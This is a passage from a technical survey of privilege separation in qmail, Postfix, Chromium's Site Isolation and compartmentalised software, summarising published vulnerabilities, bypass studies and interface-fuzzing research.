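In May 2005 the security researcher Georgi Guninski reported three flaws in how qmail handled very large amounts of data. Qmail stored data lengths in 32-bit numbers, which cannot go much beyond four billion. Bernstein denied that this was a security hole, because "nobody gives gigabytes of memory to each qmail-smtpd process". That process receives mail from the network, and with limited memory it would never hold enough data to overflow those numbers.

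In 2007 Bernstein wrote that the closest qmail had come to a security hole was an unchecked counter that Guninski had pointed out. The standard configuration had prevented any harm, he wrote, but the same operation in another context "could easily have caused a disastrous bug".

Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) reports that the flaws also affected another part of qmail, qmail-local, which delivers mail, including mail from outside, to users on the machine. Qualys examined many ready-made qmail packages, and all of them limited memory for qmail-smtpd but not for qmail-local. On a default installation of Debian Linux, the researchers could send a message that ran commands of their choosing as almost any user.

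Bernstein replied that he ran every qmail service with a memory limit of about 12 megabytes and recommended that others do the same. He paid no bounty. According to Qualys' *Re* (2020), an email to Guninski, he considered it a vulnerability in the operating system's startup scripts, not in qmail. But people who installed qmail had little reason to know about the limit. Solar Designer (2020), in *Re*, another message in that discussion, searched the qmail 1.03 files and found no mention that safe use required a memory limit. The qmail website advertised that only memory limited the length of a header line.

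Whichever program was at fault, the memory limit was part of qmail's trusted computing base, and it was set in scripts that other people wrote. Solar Designer argues that this made qmail "unnecessarily fragile" and that a limit inside the program would depend less on its surroundings. The patch from Qualys added such a limit by making qmail's memory allocator reject very large requests.

This case gives both sides some support. Bernstein had said that a bug anywhere in qmail could be a security hole, and this bug was one. The attacker could act as nearly any user on the machine and read or change that person's files, which are most of what a mail server has to protect. Minimising privilege still helped, though it did not fix the flaw. Because qmail-local runs as the person receiving the message and never as the superuser, the attacker did not get the superuser's powers.

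Qualys also found a smaller flaw that does not fit Bernstein's claim that minimising privilege "almost never fixes the holes". Debian's package included qmail-verify, a third-party program that checked whether an address existed. It ran as the superuser, and a local user could use it to learn whether a file existed in a directory they were not allowed to see. The patch fixed this by reducing the program's privilege. Before looking for a file, the patched program switches to the account of the user whose address it is checking.

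### What the bugs in Postfix could do

Postfix has also depended on an assumption about the operating system that stopped being true. In 2008 a researcher found that a local user could gain extra privileges on Linux and Solaris. Those systems had changed how they treated links between files, which broke the assumption (Postfix, 2008). Systems that followed the published standard were unaffected.

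A much larger test came in 2026, when AI-assisted audits found many old bugs in Postfix. Qualys used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's security team also reported bugs. More than half of the defects fixed in one release were at least 20 years old. Venema wrote in the Postfix announcement (2026) that he had always known there would be mistakes, which was why Postfix had "its architecture and safety nets". He added that the error rate, in over 150,000 lines of code, was still lower than he had designed for. At his average before Postfix of one bug per 1,000 lines, that much code would contain about 150 bugs.

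The public notices from that year describe limited damage:

| Notice in 2026 | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| May, Ubuntu's *USN-8253-1* (2026) | An outsider could crash Postfix |
| July, Postfix (2026) | Remote denial of service, or memory corruption by a local user |
| September, Postfix (2026) | Remote denial of service, or SMTP smuggling |
| November, CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Postfix* (2026) | Remote denial of service, or loss of confidentiality |

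None of these notices lists a remote takeover of the machine, which was the usual outcome in Venema's table of Sendmail advisories. That fits his case for containment, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because many bugs that crash a program could never have given an attacker control of it. Those bugs do not test the barriers between processes. Postfix limits the harm from a crash because a supervising process restarts servers that stop unexpectedly.

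SMTP smuggling is a harder case for containment. The attacker hides extra mail commands in data that two programs interpret differently. *Postfix opravuje niekoľko zraniteľností*, from the Czech academic network CESNET, rates the September flaw as a serious threat to integrity, with no effect on confidentiality or availability. The attacker needs no new powers on the machine, because the aim is to get the server to accept mail commands it should reject.

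The histories of these programs can't show how much each approach contributed. Bortzmeyer (2010), in *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*, criticizes Bernstein for comparing qmail only with Sendmail and ignoring Postfix and other mail servers. The omission matters because qmail had both fewer bugs and better separation than Sendmail. Postfix would have been a more useful comparison, but its author was also unusually careful, so its record doesn't isolate the effect of separation either.

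### A parser that can alter every message

Suppose a mail server sends every incoming message through a parser that tidies the headers and returns the finished message for delivery. The parser has its own account and an empty directory, and it cannot use the network or start other programs. The cleanup process in Postfix does a similar job, and Venema shows a setup in which all mail passes through an outside spam and virus filter.

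An attacker who takes over the parser with a malformed message still can't read the disk or connect to another machine. But if the same process handles the next message, the attacker can change the bank details on an invoice or add their own address to the list of recipients. The delivery process, which has network access, will then send them a copy.

The barrier between the processes still holds. Lefeuvre and colleagues define integrity in a divided program as a guarantee that code cannot write outside its own compartment, and the hijacked parser never does so. It only returns a message, as it is supposed to, and the delivery process cannot detect that the contents are wrong.

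Removing more of the parser's system privileges would achieve little, because it has hardly any left. The designer has to change what the parser receives or what the rest of the server accepts from it. If each message got a new process, an attacker who hijacked the parser could affect only their own message, which they could have written differently anyway. Starting a process takes time, which is partly why Postfix reuses them. Alternatively, the parser could return only the recipient's address, while the original message travels by a separate route where the parser cannot alter it. A hijacked parser could then send a message to the wrong person but could not rewrite it.

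Separate processes are not enough if the program's job is to judge the message. A spammer who hijacks a spam filter can make it mark their message as clean, even if the filter sees only that message. Bernstein says his examples assume the source may control the output. That is reasonable when the output is a picture, but a spammer should not control the filter's verdict. Removing the filter's other powers protects the rest of the machine, but the filter remains trusted as long as the server acts on its verdict. The same problem arises when a planner relies on a quarantined model's answers.

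## What happened at the boundary inside web browsers?

A web browser has a harder version of the mail server's problem. It reads pages from strangers and has to run the programs that many of them contain. It also stores the user's passwords and the cookies that keep the user logged in to websites. Google's developers built Chrome in 2008 around a split that protects the user's computer from web pages. In 2018 they added a second split, which protects websites from each other. Researchers have since catalogued 39 ways around the second split. In most of them, the privileged process failed to check what an unprivileged process sent it, often a claim about which website that process was handling.

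### The rendering engine and the browser kernel

Until 2008 most browsers ran as one program with one set of privileges, so one suitable bug let an attacker read the user's files or install software. In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis described a different design for Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, and compared it to privilege separation in OpenSSH.

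Chromium has two main modules. The rendering engine turns a page's code into a picture and runs in a sandbox. The browser kernel deals with the operating system on the user's behalf.

| Rendering engine (sandboxed) | Browser kernel (privileged) |
|---|---|
| Reading HTML, CSS and XML | Cookies, browsing history and saved passwords |
| Decoding images | Network connections and their encryption |
| Running JavaScript, the language of programs in web pages | Downloads and the clipboard |
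| Laying out and drawing the page | Windows and the address bar |

Barth and colleagues put most of the parsing in the rendering engine because parsers had caused so many past vulnerabilities. The rendering engine decodes even the small icon that a website shows beside its name. The kernel downloads the icon file and sends it to a rendering engine, which returns a plain bitmap that the kernel copies to the screen. Bernstein had recommended much the same treatment for JPEG files a year earlier. The designers made some exceptions for speed and simplicity, such as having the kernel read the headers of web responses and decompress their contents.

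The rendering engine depends on the kernel for almost everything outside its own memory, so the designers had to decide what each request could do.

- **Display and typing.** The rendering engine draws the page in memory, and the kernel copies the result into the page's part of the window. The kernel also receives every keystroke first and forwards it only if the user is typing into the page.
- **Uploads.** The kernel shows the dialog in which the user picks a file, and it records the choice. That rendering engine may then upload that file and no other. The user grants the permission by choosing the file, so the browser does not have to ask a separate question.
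- **Downloads.** The kernel saves files only in a designated folder and refuses certain dangerous file names.
- **Web addresses.** The kernel fetches any ordinary web address on request, but it refuses most requests for files on the user's own disk.

### Testing the design on other browsers' bugs

Chromium was too new to have its own record of vulnerabilities, so Barth and colleagues tested its design against the 129 that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched between July 2007 and July 2008. They worked out which Chromium module each one would have been in. Fifty-four of the vulnerabilities let an attacker run arbitrary code. Of those, 38 (70.4%) would have been in the rendering engine, where the sandbox would have limited what the attacker's code could do. Another 11 would have been in the browser kernel. Barth and colleagues could not classify the other five, four of which involved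 ActiveX, a Microsoft technology for browser plug-ins.

The figure is close to the two thirds that Provos and colleagues estimated for OpenSSH, but the browser data give some reason to doubt their assumption that bugs spread evenly. Chromium's rendering engine had about 1,000,000 lines and the kernel about 700,000, so the rendering engine held 59% of the code. Yet it would have held 38 (78%) of the 49 code-execution flaws that Barth and colleagues could classify. This fits the idea that such flaws cluster in code that handles untrusted data. The comparison is rough because it uses line counts from Chromium but flaws from other browsers. The designers had also chosen which components to sandbox partly by their history of flaws, so a test on recent flaws was likely to favor their design.

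Eight of the 11 kernel flaws arose because the browser did not properly validate the inputs it passed to the operating system. In one, the browser passed Windows a link meant for another program without neutralising its special characters. Barth and colleagues point out that more sandboxing would not have helped, because some part of the browser must eventually make these calls to the operating system. So even in 2008, most serious flaws on the privileged side were failures to check a request, and relatively few were memory errors.

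By default, Chromium's sandbox did not cover plug-ins such as Flash Player. Existing plug-ins were written to run with full access to the computer, so Chromium gave them all the user's privileges, and a bug in one could still let an attacker install software. The designers also did not try to stop one website from attacking another.

### A hijacked renderer could ask for any site's data

Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a page on one website from reading the user's data on another. Without it, any page could read the user's email open in another tab. An origin is the combination of a protocol such as https, a full host name and a port number.

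Chromium's kernel left this rule to the rendering engine. The kernel treated the rendering engine as a black box that takes in a page's code and returns a picture, which kept the kernel's own checks simple. It tracked which files each rendering engine could upload, but not which website the engine was acting for. An attacker who hijacked a rendering engine could therefore obtain every website's cookies and all the saved passwords. Barth and colleagues listed this among the attacks their design did not address.

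The team ran into this limit before Chrome's first public test version. They learned that a library for reading XML let a web page pull in content from addresses it should not have been able to read. When they tried this in Chromium, the kernel refused to fetch a file from the user's disk but did fetch pages from other websites, because it always allowed requests for web addresses. The team fixed the flaw in the rendering engine before release.

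A stricter kernel would have broken many websites. Pages routinely include images and style sheets from other sites, and a kernel that receives only a list of requested addresses cannot distinguish a harmless image from someone's bank statement. Several research browsers had isolated websites or pages more strictly, but they did not work with many existing sites. One of them, the OP browser, lacked features that Gmail needed. It also decoded images inside the process of the page that displayed them, so an attacker's image on an honest website could take over that website's process. This design would also break Bernstein's rule that each run of a converter should handle data from only one source.

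### Site Isolation and the process lock

By the late 2010s, much of what attackers wanted was in users' web accounts, which the 2008 design did not protect from a hijacked rendering engine. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google changed Chrome so that each renderer, the process that runs the rendering engine, handles documents from only one site. If a news page contains another company's payment form, a different renderer draws the form. The kernel, now called the browser process, coordinates the renderers.

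A site is coarser than an origin. It consists of the protocol and the registered domain, so mail.example.com and shop.example.com belong to the same site and can share a process. Reis and colleagues chose sites because up to 13.4% of page loads use an old feature that changes a page's origin while it is open, which a process assigned to one origin could not handle.

Site Isolation's threat model includes two kinds of attacker. The first can read a renderer's memory but cannot control the process. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which exploit the way processors execute instructions before knowing whether they are needed, made this possible from ordinary JavaScript. Site Isolation limits the damage by keeping other sites' data out of that memory. The second attacker fully controls the renderer and can send the browser process any message, including a request that claims to come from a different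 site.

To deal with forged requests, the browser process needs its own record of which site each renderer belongs to. It makes this record before the renderer receives its first web content. Drescher, Klein and Johns, in *Are your Sites Truly Isolated?* (2026), call the record the process lock. It cannot change during the renderer's lifetime, and it is stored in the browser process's memory, where a hijacked renderer cannot alter it.

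The browser process can use the lock in two ways. It can check each message against the lock, and refuse a request for one site's cookies if the renderer is locked to another. Or it can give the renderer a communication channel that works for only one site, so that the renderer cannot express a request for another site's data. The second method is close to Hardy's capability, because the right to the data comes with the channel and does not depend on a name in the message. Chromium uses both methods. According to its *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers*, a renderer accesses cookies through an object restricted to its own site, while the browser process checks many requests for saved passwords against the lock.

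An uncompromised renderer has its own checks and should never send an illegal request. If the browser process receives one, it assumes something has gone wrong and terminates the renderer. OpenSSH treats an invalid request in much the same way.

Pages may load images and scripts from other sites, so even with the lock, a malicious page could request a private document as though it were an image. The image would fail to display, but the document would already be in the renderer's memory. Chrome therefore filters responses before they reach the renderer, and blocks HTML, XML and the data format JSON when they come from another site that has not allowed the access. Many websites mislabel their scripts as HTML, so the filter inspects the start of each response to confirm its type, and lets doubtful cases through. The filter does not protect images, which still enter the renderer of the page that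 displays them.

Site Isolation was far more work than the OpenSSH split. It took five years and around 350 contributors, who changed or added about 450,000 lines. Reis and colleagues found that it increased memory use by 9–13% in practice and page-load time by less than 2.25%. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome 67 gave all sites their own processes on desktop computers, and Chrome 77 did the same on Android, but only for sites that users log in to. Firefox followed in 2021.

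Site isolation also gave the browser process more to do. One renderer used to handle a search for a word on a page. Now the browser process has to collect partial results from several renderers without letting one site learn what another site's frame contains. Reis and colleagues accept that such changes may add code and data to the privileged side, which is what worried Bernstein. Their answer is to move large components, such as the network code, into separate sandboxed processes.

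Reis and colleagues found 94 bugs reported between 2014 and 2018 that would have let one site reach another's documents, and concluded that Site Isolation mitigates such bugs by design, within its stated limits. New reports fell from nine in the six months before deployment to two in the six months after. These numbers are small, and bug hunters may have moved on to other targets. Reis and colleagues expected them to turn to the process assignments and the browser process's checks.

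### Attackers need a second flaw

A bug in the rendering engine now gives an attacker control of one sandboxed process and access to one site's data. The attacker also needs a flaw in the operating system or in one of Chrome's more privileged processes to reach the user's files, and usually needs a flaw in how the browser process tracks sites or checks requests to reach another site's data. Messages between processes are a natural place to look for such flaws, because a hijacked renderer can already send them.

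Chrome sends those messages through a system called Mojo. A programmer lists the permitted requests and their data types in a definition file, and a tool generates the code that packs and unpacks them. Mojo can carry many separate channels over one connection, so a new channel adds little overhead. Developers have therefore created many small interfaces, each of which needs its own checks. Firefox also uses Mojo for the lowest layer of its messaging.

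In March 2025 the security company Kaspersky caught attackers using a Mojo flaw. The attackers had emailed media outlets, universities, government bodies and banks in Russia with invitations to a Russian policy forum. Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori* reports that anyone who opened the link in the email in Chrome or a related browser could be infected without doing anything else. Kaspersky concluded that the attack used at least two flaws. The first, which its researchers never obtained, apparently let the attackers run their code in the renderer. The second let that code escape the sandbox.

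The second flaw, CVE-2025-2783, was an incomplete check on handles, the numbers Windows programs use to refer to files, processes and other objects. A few special handle values, such as the one that means "the current process", refer to different objects depending on which process uses them. Chrome's privileged process passes handles between processes that lack the right to do so themselves. It checked for one of the special values but not the others. If a renderer sent one it did not check for, the privileged process could give away access to part of itself.

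The flaw made the privileged process a confused deputy and involved no memory error. Kaspersky's researchers were puzzled at first because the attack got past the sandbox without "any obviously malicious or prohibited actions". A safeguard that terminates misbehaving renderers has little to react to in such an attack.

In MITRE's *CVE-2025-2783* (2025), Google describes the flaw as an incorrect handle in Mojo on Windows that allowed a sandbox escape, and rates its severity as high. Kaspersky's researchers reported it on 20 March, according to Security Affairs' *Google fixed first Chrome zero-day in 2025*, and Google released a fix five days later. Firefox's developers then found a similar pattern in their own message code and fixed it too.

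Cybersecurity Help's *Fedora 42 update for chromium* (2026) lists a later Mojo flaw, CVE-2026-8523, a use-after-free that developers repaired in May 2026. It is the same type of memory error as the second PAM flaw in OpenSSH, whereas the handle bug was a failure to check a well-formed request.

### What let attackers around Site Isolation

Drescher and colleagues studied the other kind of second flaw, which exposes another website's data. They read 1,328 bug reports for Chrome and Firefox, selected by tracker labels and by mentions of Site Isolation in a public vulnerability database. They counted only reports filed after each browser had introduced the feature. Of these, 39 described a real way to bypass Site Isolation. The researchers sorted the bypasses by what had gone wrong in the browser process.

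| What went wrong | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The browser process made no check | 28 | A renderer could register a document under another site's address |
| A check existed, but an attacker could avoid it | 4 | The check did not run for a renderer that was shutting down |
| The browser process had the wrong site on record | 6 | A new blank window got the identity of the wrong page |

These numbers add up to 38. The full list in the study's appendix has 39 entries, but Drescher and colleagues could not classify two of them because the reports remain hidden from the public. The other 37 are 27 missing checks, four avoidable checks and six wrong records, so the summary includes one more missing check than the list does. In both, missing checks account for roughly seven in ten of the bypasses.

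The first two examples in the table are successive failures of the same interface. Web pages can create temporary documents in memory and give each one an address. In 2018 the browser process accepted these addresses from a renderer without checking that they belonged to the renderer's own site. A hijacked renderer could use another site's name in an address, and the browser would later run the attacker's document as if it came from that site. Chrome's developers added a check against the process lock. But when a renderer was closing, the browser process might already have deleted the record that held the lock, so the check was skipped instead of failing closed. A hijacked renderer could therefore avoid the check by signalling that it was closing and then continuing to run.

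The third example has a different cause. A new blank window takes its identity from the page that opened it. In one situation, the browser process called the wrong function and used the identity of the outermost page instead, which could belong to another site, even though the renderer had worked out the identity correctly. Checking a request against the privileged side's record only helps if the record is right, and the browser process has to keep that record accurate through every redirect, embedded frame and press of the back button.

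Drescher and colleagues found that, to exploit these flaws, a hijacked renderer typically had to skip the security checks in its own code and give a false site or address in a message. It rarely had to falsify other values. OpenSSH's username flaw worked on the same principle.

Some bypasses required no false claim. In one Firefox bug, the browser process sent cookies to all renderers, including those with no right to them, so a hijacked renderer only had to read them. A privileged process that checks every incoming request can still leak data in the messages it sends.

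### A month of automated testing

Ordinary testing tends to miss these flaws because an uncompromised renderer never sends the false message. The flaws also don't crash the browser, so tools that look for memory errors don't detect them. Drescher and colleagues built a fuzzer, a program that tests software with large amounts of partly random input, to behave like a hijacked renderer.

The fuzzer generates web pages for two sites, an attacker and a victim. It opens them in a modified browser, where it switches off the checks in the attacker's renderer and randomly changes the sites and addresses in that renderer's outgoing messages. The victim's pages store a secret marker in cookies and other places. The fuzzer reports a data leak if the marker appears in a message to the attacker's renderer, and it also raises an alarm if one renderer handles documents from both sites.

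They first tried it on old versions of Chrome with three known flaws. It found one in less than a minute, another after about 14 minutes and the third after 11.4 hours. To test the alarms separately, they reproduced five more known bypasses, and the alarms caught four, bringing the total to seven out of eight with the original three.

They then ran 50 copies at once for two weeks on each of two more recent browser versions, Chromium 127 and Firefox 121. They found four security bugs:

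- **Firefox's browsing history.** Pages can change the address stored in their history entry, as long as the new address has the same origin. Only the renderer enforced this condition. A hijacked renderer could store another site's address, and the browser process would later load that site's page into the attacker's process. This gave the attacker complete control over the user's session on the other site.
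- **Visited links in Firefox.** The browser process told every renderer which links the user had visited, so that pages could colour them differently. A hijacked renderer could therefore see the addresses the user opened.
- **Unfiltered responses in Firefox.** Firefox had no equivalent of Chrome's filter for HTML and data files from other sites. Its developers already knew about this and were working on one.
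- **Window names in Chrome.** A label that a page can attach to its window stayed in place when the user moved on to another website, which could then read it.

Mozilla, which develops Firefox, fixed the history flaw within three months as CVE-2024-9392, and Drescher and colleagues received an $8,000 reward. The other three flaws were less severe and remained unfixed when they wrote the paper. The fuzzer found only one serious new flaw in a month, but it covered only a small share of the browsers' code, changed only sites and addresses, and left out browser extensions. It was also built to look for false claims about identity, so its results can't show how common that mistake is compared with others.

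A test that leaves the untrusted side's own safeguards on can make the trusted side look more secure than it is. Browser developers often test with extra internal checks switched on, many of them in the renderer. With these checks on, the fuzzer could not reproduce one of the three known flaws and took about three times as long to find the other two. The checks kept stopping the renderer when it misbehaved, which a real attacker would prevent.

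The other result concerns terminating suspicious renderers. Between 9% and 13% of test runs ended that way, which slowed the work, so Drescher and colleagues tried removing the safeguard. The fuzzer then reported bypasses that did not work in a normal browser. An invalid message could leave the browser process in an inconsistent state, and terminating the renderer had prevented attackers from exploiting that state.

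The newest bypass in their catalogue dates from 2024, but developers are still fixing this kind of bug. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) for Chrome 153, released in September, contains 230 security fixes. At least four are in Site Isolation itself, for missing or incorrect authorisation or poor input validation, and Google labels at least four others "Confused deputy". Around 60 fixes across the browser concern missing or incorrect authorisation. Google found most of these bugs itself and rated most of them medium or low. The one-line descriptions do not show how many of the bugs an attacker could exploit only from a hijacked renderer, but they do show that missing checks remain a large part of the work of securing a browser, eight years after Site Isolation arrived.

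### The Rule of 2

Chrome's developers also have a rule for deciding where new code may run. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* allows a piece of code to have no more than two of these three properties:

- it handles untrustworthy input;
- its programming language does not prevent memory errors, as is the case with C and C++;
- it runs with high privilege.

The reasoning is that untrustworthy input gives an attacker a way in, an unsafe language makes it likely that a mistake will let them take control, and high privilege makes that control valuable. Code with only two of these properties is much less dangerous. The rule is largely a response to Chrome's own history. As of March 2019, all but about five of 130 publicly listed critical bugs were obviously due to memory corruption. Chrome's security team generally rejects new code that has all three properties. Meta has since adapted the rule for AI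 agents.

A developer can comply by writing the code in a safe language such as Rust, running it in a sandbox, or accepting data only from a source whose identity the browser can verify cryptographically, such as Google's own update service. A fourth option is to have a sandboxed process convert the input into a simpler format, as Chromium already did with website icons in 2008. The privileged process then only reads a plain grid of pixels, which is simple enough to handle safely.

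The privileged process still has to unpack the Mojo message that carries the pixels, and it does so in C++, which breaks a strict reading of the rule. Chromium's developers accept the risk because they need the speed, fuzzers can test this code well, and a small piece of unpacking code is easier to secure than a whole image decoder. They make similar exceptions for a few other well-tested components. They also acknowledge older violations, including network code on Windows that by default handles untrusted data in C++ without a sandbox.

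The rule mainly addresses memory errors, so it does little to prevent the flaws that Drescher and colleagues catalogued. Most of those involved well-formed messages that the browser process unpacked correctly and then trusted. Rewriting the browser process in Rust would not have added the missing checks. The rule's documentation warns that a file path can arrive intact and still point outside the folder where it belongs. It also tells developers to validate the results of sandboxed parsing in the browser process, since a hijacked renderer could have produced them.

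## Does a smaller interface make a safer one?

The number of requests an interface accepts is a poor guide to its safety, although a short list, like the one OpenSSH's monitor process accepts, does leave an attacker few options. *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu et al., 2023) reports tests of 36 interfaces in 25 popular applications, which found 629 potential vulnerabilities. Interfaces with more functions did not tend to have more flaws, and the complexity of the data that crossed the boundary mattered more.

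### How a safe function call becomes unsafe

Functions in an undivided program usually accept input from each other without checking it. If a developer later moves some of them into a sandbox, any call from the sandbox may come from an attacker, so code that was correct before can become a vulnerability.

ImageMagick, a program for converting images, uses a library called libghostscript that has a history of serious bugs. A research tool called Cali moves this library into a separate process. But ImageMagick gives the library a function for delivering messages, and that function copies each message to whatever address the library supplies. This was harmless while ImageMagick could trust the library. After the split, a hijacked library could use the function to overwrite any part of ImageMagick's memory, so the separation would not protect ImageMagick.

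Lefeuvre and colleagues sort interface vulnerabilities into three classes:

- **Leaked data.** The trusted side sends a record that it has only partly filled in, and the unused space still holds a fragment of a secret key.
- **Corrupted data.** The untrusted side gives a false length for a message, and the trusted side reads past the end of it.
- **Wrong order or timing.** The trusted side offers one function for setting up and another for doing the work, and a hijacked component calls the second one first. The use-after-free found in OpenSSH's PAM code in 2015 belongs here.

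### Simulating a hijacked component

To look for these flaws, the researchers built a fuzzer called ConfFuzz. It runs an undivided program and treats one part of it, such as a library, as if an attacker had taken it over. When that part exchanges data with the rest of the program, ConfFuzz may alter the arguments of a function call, its return value, or memory that both sides use. It suits the change to the type of data. For example, it may replace a pointer (a memory address) with an invalid one, or set a number to the largest value its type can hold.

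A separate tool reports when the program misuses memory. ConfFuzz then discards duplicate crashes and those in which the supposedly hijacked part harmed only itself. It also repeats the run with fewer changes to find the smallest set that still causes the crash. Early in a test, it alters data at every opportunity. Once new crashes become rare, it mostly leaves the first exchanges unaltered so that the program gets further before it crashes.

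The researchers tested 39 combinations of program and interface. In 31, a hijacked part inside a sandbox attacked the program outside. In the other eight, the rest of the program attacked a safebox that protected something valuable, such as encryption keys. Sixteen of the 39 came from earlier research on 12 tools for dividing programs, and only two of those tools offered any protection against interface flaws. ConfFuzz recorded 15,371 crashes from 629 distinct flaws.

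### One function with 71 flaws and 47 functions with none

| Interface | Functions | Functions tested | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing XML with the libxml2 library | 47 | 47 | 0 |
| Apache web server to its Markdown module | 1 | 1 | 71 |
| The same module to the Markdown library it uses | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Nginx web server to the OpenSSL encryption library | 96 | 11 | 39 |
| Nginx to OpenSSL's internal key functions | 4 | 2 | 46 |

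Across all the tests, the number of functions and the number of flaws had a correlation between −0.1 and 0.1. A straight-line relationship with the number of functions therefore accounts for less than 1% of the variation in flaws.

Apache's single function passes the module a record that describes the current web request. The record has more than 75 fields, and over 60% of them are pointers, many of which lead to other complicated records about the connection and the server. Most modules need only some of this data. The interface has only one function, but it is large when measured by the data it shares. Moving the boundary to the Markdown library gives comparable protection with less than a fifth of the flaws, because the library never receives Apache's internal records.

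The four other module interfaces in the study also had many flaws. Designers of module systems expose a program's internals to make modules fast and flexible. Lefeuvre and colleagues point out that several research projects had assumed modular programs would be easy to divide safely.

Three of the 39 tests found no flaws, and in all three the data flowed only one way. In one, the BIND name server sends statistics to libxml2, which saves them to a file. In another, the Unix program su sends log entries to a logging library. Neither library sends anything back, so a hijacked one has no return data to corrupt. The researchers checked by hand that no such flaw was possible. The Squid web proxy uses a different part of libxml2 that does return data, and ConfFuzz found 12 flaws there. A one-way interface is an excellent choice, but only for a component that doesn't need an answer.

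Corrupted data can also affect components beyond the one that first receives it. The download program curl takes data from a library that handles web connections and passes it to its encryption library. ConfFuzz crashed the encryption library by corrupting data in the web-connection library, although the two libraries never communicate directly. Checking the data when it reaches curl may not prevent this, because curl may lack the encryption library's rules for valid data.

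### When a repair means redesigning the interface

At least eight research projects have tried to protect the secret keys in OpenSSL by isolating all or part of the library. Some put the boundary around the whole library, and others around the few internal functions that use keys. Lefeuvre and colleagues could extract keys across either boundary, using a single flaw each time, even though the second approach leaves less code to trust and is supposed to be more robust.

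The internal encryption function let its caller specify where to find both the data and the key, without checking that the caller had identified each correctly. One extra check can't fix this, because the function keeps no record of which keys exist. The protected side would have to track where its valid keys are, reject any data that overlaps them, and control how the program creates and loads keys. OpenSSH avoids the problem because the child process can request a signature but cannot choose a location in the monitor process's memory. The researchers expect the repairs for a boundary around all of OpenSSL to come close to a rewrite.

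They also recommend some general rules for the trusted side. It should copy incoming data before checking it, so that nobody can change it afterwards. It should set aside memory itself instead of accepting an address from the other side, and enforce the order of requests. It should also check incoming data before doing anything else, including handling errors. About 42% of the crashes needed more than one change to the data. In many of the sandbox cases, one change pushed the program into its error-handling code, which then used another corrupted value. If the trusted side can't check an object, the boundary is probably in the wrong place.

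### Most of these boundaries were hypothetical

Most of the programs that ConfFuzz tested were not divided at the boundaries it examined. The 629 findings are flaws that the programs would have if a developer split them there without adding checks, and a careful developer would add some. Many of the flaws might only crash the program. Others are more serious, because the attacker could influence which address the program used in more than 70% of the flaws that caused an illegal read and 66% of those that caused an illegal write.

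Some of the findings did affect software as people use it. ConfFuzz led the researchers to a bug in sudo, a program that lets users run commands with another account's powers. The bug, now listed as CVE-2022-43995, was more than a decade old. The code assumed that every password had at least eight characters, so anyone could trigger the bug by typing a shorter one.

The other was in Nginx, which does use privilege separation. Its worker processes handle network traffic, and a privileged master process supervises them. If a worker crashes, the master releases any locks it held in shared memory so other workers don't wait forever. The master trusted the contents of those locks, which a hijacked worker could have corrupted. The flaw was also about ten years old, and its impact was low because it allowed only very limited changes to the master's memory. The 2024 survey by Lefeuvre and colleagues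 describes Nginx's interface as very thin, with almost no communication from the workers to the master. But workers can also affect the master through shared locks, which are easy to overlook because they don't look like messages.

ConfFuzz misses many interface flaws because it only detects misuse of memory. It would not detect a hijacked OpenSSH child that gives a second username, or most of the known bypasses of Site Isolation, because those involve well-formed messages with false claims. The researchers did not look for leaked data, and they only partially tested the order of requests. In many interfaces, they tested only some of the functions, such as 11 of OpenSSL's 96.

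The correlation therefore compares the size of different interfaces with the flaws that this particular tool could find. Removing a function from an existing interface can still make it safer. OpenSSH's developers removed a real risk when they dropped compression before login, because there were no longer any compression requests to check. But an interface with few functions can still pass a lot of data, and merging ten simple requests into one complicated record probably makes the interface less safe.

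### Trusting answers from an untrusted operating system

The trusted side can also be the one that makes the requests. *Iago Attacks* (Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) considers a trusted program running on a malicious operating system. Overshadow, one of the systems designed for this situation, encrypts the program's memory whenever the operating system might look at it. This stops the operating system from reading or changing the program's data directly, but the program still depends on it for memory, files and the time. The paper shows that false answers to these requests are enough to make a program undermine its own security.

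A malicious operating system can do harm even by answering a request that seems safe. Overshadow's designers had considered it safe for a process to ask the operating system for the number that identifies it. The Apache web server used this number, along with the time, to make sure that its processes did not all generate the same random values for encrypted connections. If a malicious operating system repeated both answers, Apache might accept a recording of an old connection as a new one and, for example, make the same payment twice.

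Memory is a more serious problem. A program that requests more memory relies on the operating system to return an address that is not already in use. If a malicious operating system returns one that is, the program may overwrite its own data. Checkoway and Shacham showed that this could give the operating system control of any Linux program that uses the standard function for requesting memory, which most programs do. They ran their experiments on a modified version of Linux and did not claim to have broken Overshadow itself.

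They give three reasons why the boundary is so hard to secure:

- Its designers never expected programs to distrust the operating system.
- Programs call the operating system at every level, including inside libraries that the programmer may know little about.
- Programs use answers for purposes other than the obvious one, as Apache did with process numbers.

Other researchers had suggested that a small, trusted supervisor could check the answers for the program, because checking an answer should be easier than working it out. Checkoway and Shacham doubt that it is much easier for complex tasks. To check an answer about memory, a supervisor may need to interpret almost all the information the operating system keeps about memory. They also ask whether a supervisor can always judge an answer when it arrives or must sometimes wait to see whether later answers are consistent with it.

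They concluded that programs meant to run on an untrusted operating system should be written for that purpose. Cui, Zhao and Lie later observed that an existing program is vulnerable only if it makes unsafe use of the values the operating system returns. They built a fuzzer called Emilia that finds vulnerable programs by altering those values.

### Thirty-five flaws in eight protective layers

Some processors offer enclaves, areas of memory that even the operating system cannot read. Developers usually rely on a runtime, a layer of code that is supposed to make everything entering the enclave safe. In *A Tale of Two Worlds*, Van Bulck, Oswald and colleagues (2019) reviewed the code of eight runtimes by hand, including ones from Intel, Microsoft and Google. They found 35 flaws, with at least one in each.

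Some of the mistakes were simple:

- Intel's runtime did not reset a processor setting that controls whether certain instructions move forwards or backwards through memory. Compiled programs assume they move forwards, but the untrusted side could change the setting before it entered the enclave.
- Microsoft's runtime asked the untrusted side how large a report would be, set aside that much memory, and then asked for the report. It assumed that both answers would give the same size.
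- Google's runtime rejected input that was entirely inside the enclave's memory. It should have rejected any input that was not entirely outside, because input that was partly inside could still get through.

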